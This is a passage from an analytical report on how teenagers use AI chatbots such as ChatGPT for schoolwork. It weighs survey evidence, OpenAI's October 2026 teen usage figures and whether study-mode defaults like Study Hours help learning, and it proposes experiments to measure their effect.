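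The NPR figure, from *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026), is higher than Pew's. Part of the difference may be real growth over the year. But the NPR summary combines schoolwork with emotional support, for which Pew found that only 12% of teens used chatbots, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

The Oxford survey, which Whitehead covered for iAfrica, is about exam preparation, so it's probably the least informative of the three about cheating. South Africa had the widest gap in device access among the four countries, so an average across all four may not describe learners in any one country well.

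The most direct figure on shortcuts is still from the institute's polling, which found that 63% of teens who use AI for schoolwork use it to get answers. If the same share applied to the teens in Pew's survey, about a third of all US teens would be doing this. If four in five teens use AI for schoolwork, it would be about half. These are rough estimates from different surveys, and they include teens who do it only occasionally. They don't show how many teens hand in whole assignments that a chatbot wrote.

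*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites surveys of college science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. Teenagers may use AI differently, since they have less choice of subjects.

Students give more encouraging answers when researchers ask what they want from a tutor. Only 3% of the students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* wanted the tutor to give them the correct answer directly, and over half of those who answered an open question wrote that it should never do this. Students can sincerely believe this and still ask for the answer late at night. They were also describing an ideal tutor, and many might not think of ChatGPT as a tutor when they have homework to finish.

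There is also some behavioural evidence. The large study of maths problems on the ALEKS platform, which The 74 cited in its article on homework, looked at how long students took. The researcher Rismanchian told FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, that if students were using AI as a tutor, they should be spending more time on each problem. The data showed they were spending less. Faster work could have other causes, but it's hard to explain if most students are working through hints.

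FutureEd also describes a RAND survey in which students worried that AI was weakening their critical thinking, while more of them admitted using it for schoolwork. This is a good argument for some kind of control, because many teens may want help resisting a shortcut that tempts them later. A default setting could be enough for some of them.

### OpenAI's October 2026 usage figures

OpenAI released its first report on how teens use ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, the same day Common Sense Media published its rating. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the main figures:

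- Teens spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average.
- Less than 2% of teens use it for more than three hours straight.
- In nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.
- Users with access to the teen version sent more education-related messages, and used tools such as study mode and learning visualisations.

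The last point is the only one about learning, and it's ambiguous. "Write my essay on *The Crucible*" is an education-related message, so the number could rise because teens are studying more or because they are having ChatGPT do more of their homework. The new school year also began around the time of the launch in many countries, so if OpenAI compared the same teens before and after they got the new version, it would have seen more schoolwork regardless of the features.

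The short average time isn't reassuring about homework either, because ChatGPT can write an essay in well under a minute. A teen who uses study mode properly will usually spend longer, so more time could be a good sign for learning.

The Reuters story gives no figures for how many teens have Study Hours set, or for how often teens leave study mode, choose "Show me the answer" or accept a homework reminder. OpenAI can evidently collect such data, because it measured what users did in the five minutes after a break reminder.

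A similar count for homework reminders would need a comparison group to be convincing. Many chats would end within five minutes without a break reminder, so the reminder may have caused few of the endings counted. OpenAI could withhold the homework reminder from a random sample of eligible chats and compare how many chats with and without it ended with a finished assignment.

In *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, OpenAI called its findings "early progress" and announced new flashcards and quizzes, which could be useful to students who want to study. In July, OpenAI claimed that nearly 9 in 10 teens on ChatGPT use it in a given week for "learning, information, skill-building, or productivity." That category is too broad to reveal much, since looking up a football score could arguably count as information.

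Annika Marie Schoene, who studies AI safety in health at Northeastern, told the university's news site that much of what AI companies claim about critical thinking can't be verified independently, and that the companies have no reporting requirements.

### Applying the research to ChatGPT for Teens

The Turkish experiment is a good reason for parents to care whether a teen stays in study mode. Common Sense Media's testers got whole assignments from ChatGPT with hardly any effort, and a teen who does the same probably practises even less than the Turkish students did. Those students were in a classroom with a teacher and had an exam within the hour, whereas a teen at home can paste in a worksheet and copy out the answers without reading them.

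Not every direct answer is harmful. Contractor and Reyes found a lasting gain for students who used ordinary AI as a tutor, and a teen can use ChatGPT that way without study mode. A student who has tried an equation three times may learn more from seeing the solution than from a fourth hint. The harm probably comes mostly from getting the answer before making a serious attempt. Surveys and counts of completed assignments can't show whether a student did that.

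None of these trials tests Study Hours, and the benefit of a default depends heavily on how many teens accept it. Suppose every student in a class would use the plain chatbot if there were no study mode, and would score 17% lower on the exam as a result, while students who stay in study mode lose nothing. The average loss would be about 8.5% if half the class stayed in study mode and about 15% if one in ten did. The students who leave may be the ones who would have gained most from the tutoring, which would make the default less useful than these averages suggest. Locking study mode on would produce little extra learning if most of those students switched to another chatbot.

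OpenAI could settle much of this with an experiment. It could invite families with linked accounts and randomly assign their teens to the current Study Hours, a version they can't leave, or ordinary ChatGPT. After a few months, all the teens would take the same tests without AI. The researchers would also need to ask about other chatbots, since OpenAI's data wouldn't show whether a teen had switched to one. The Estonian study has enough students of roughly the right age, but it could answer the question about defaults only if it varied how easily students can leave the tutoring.
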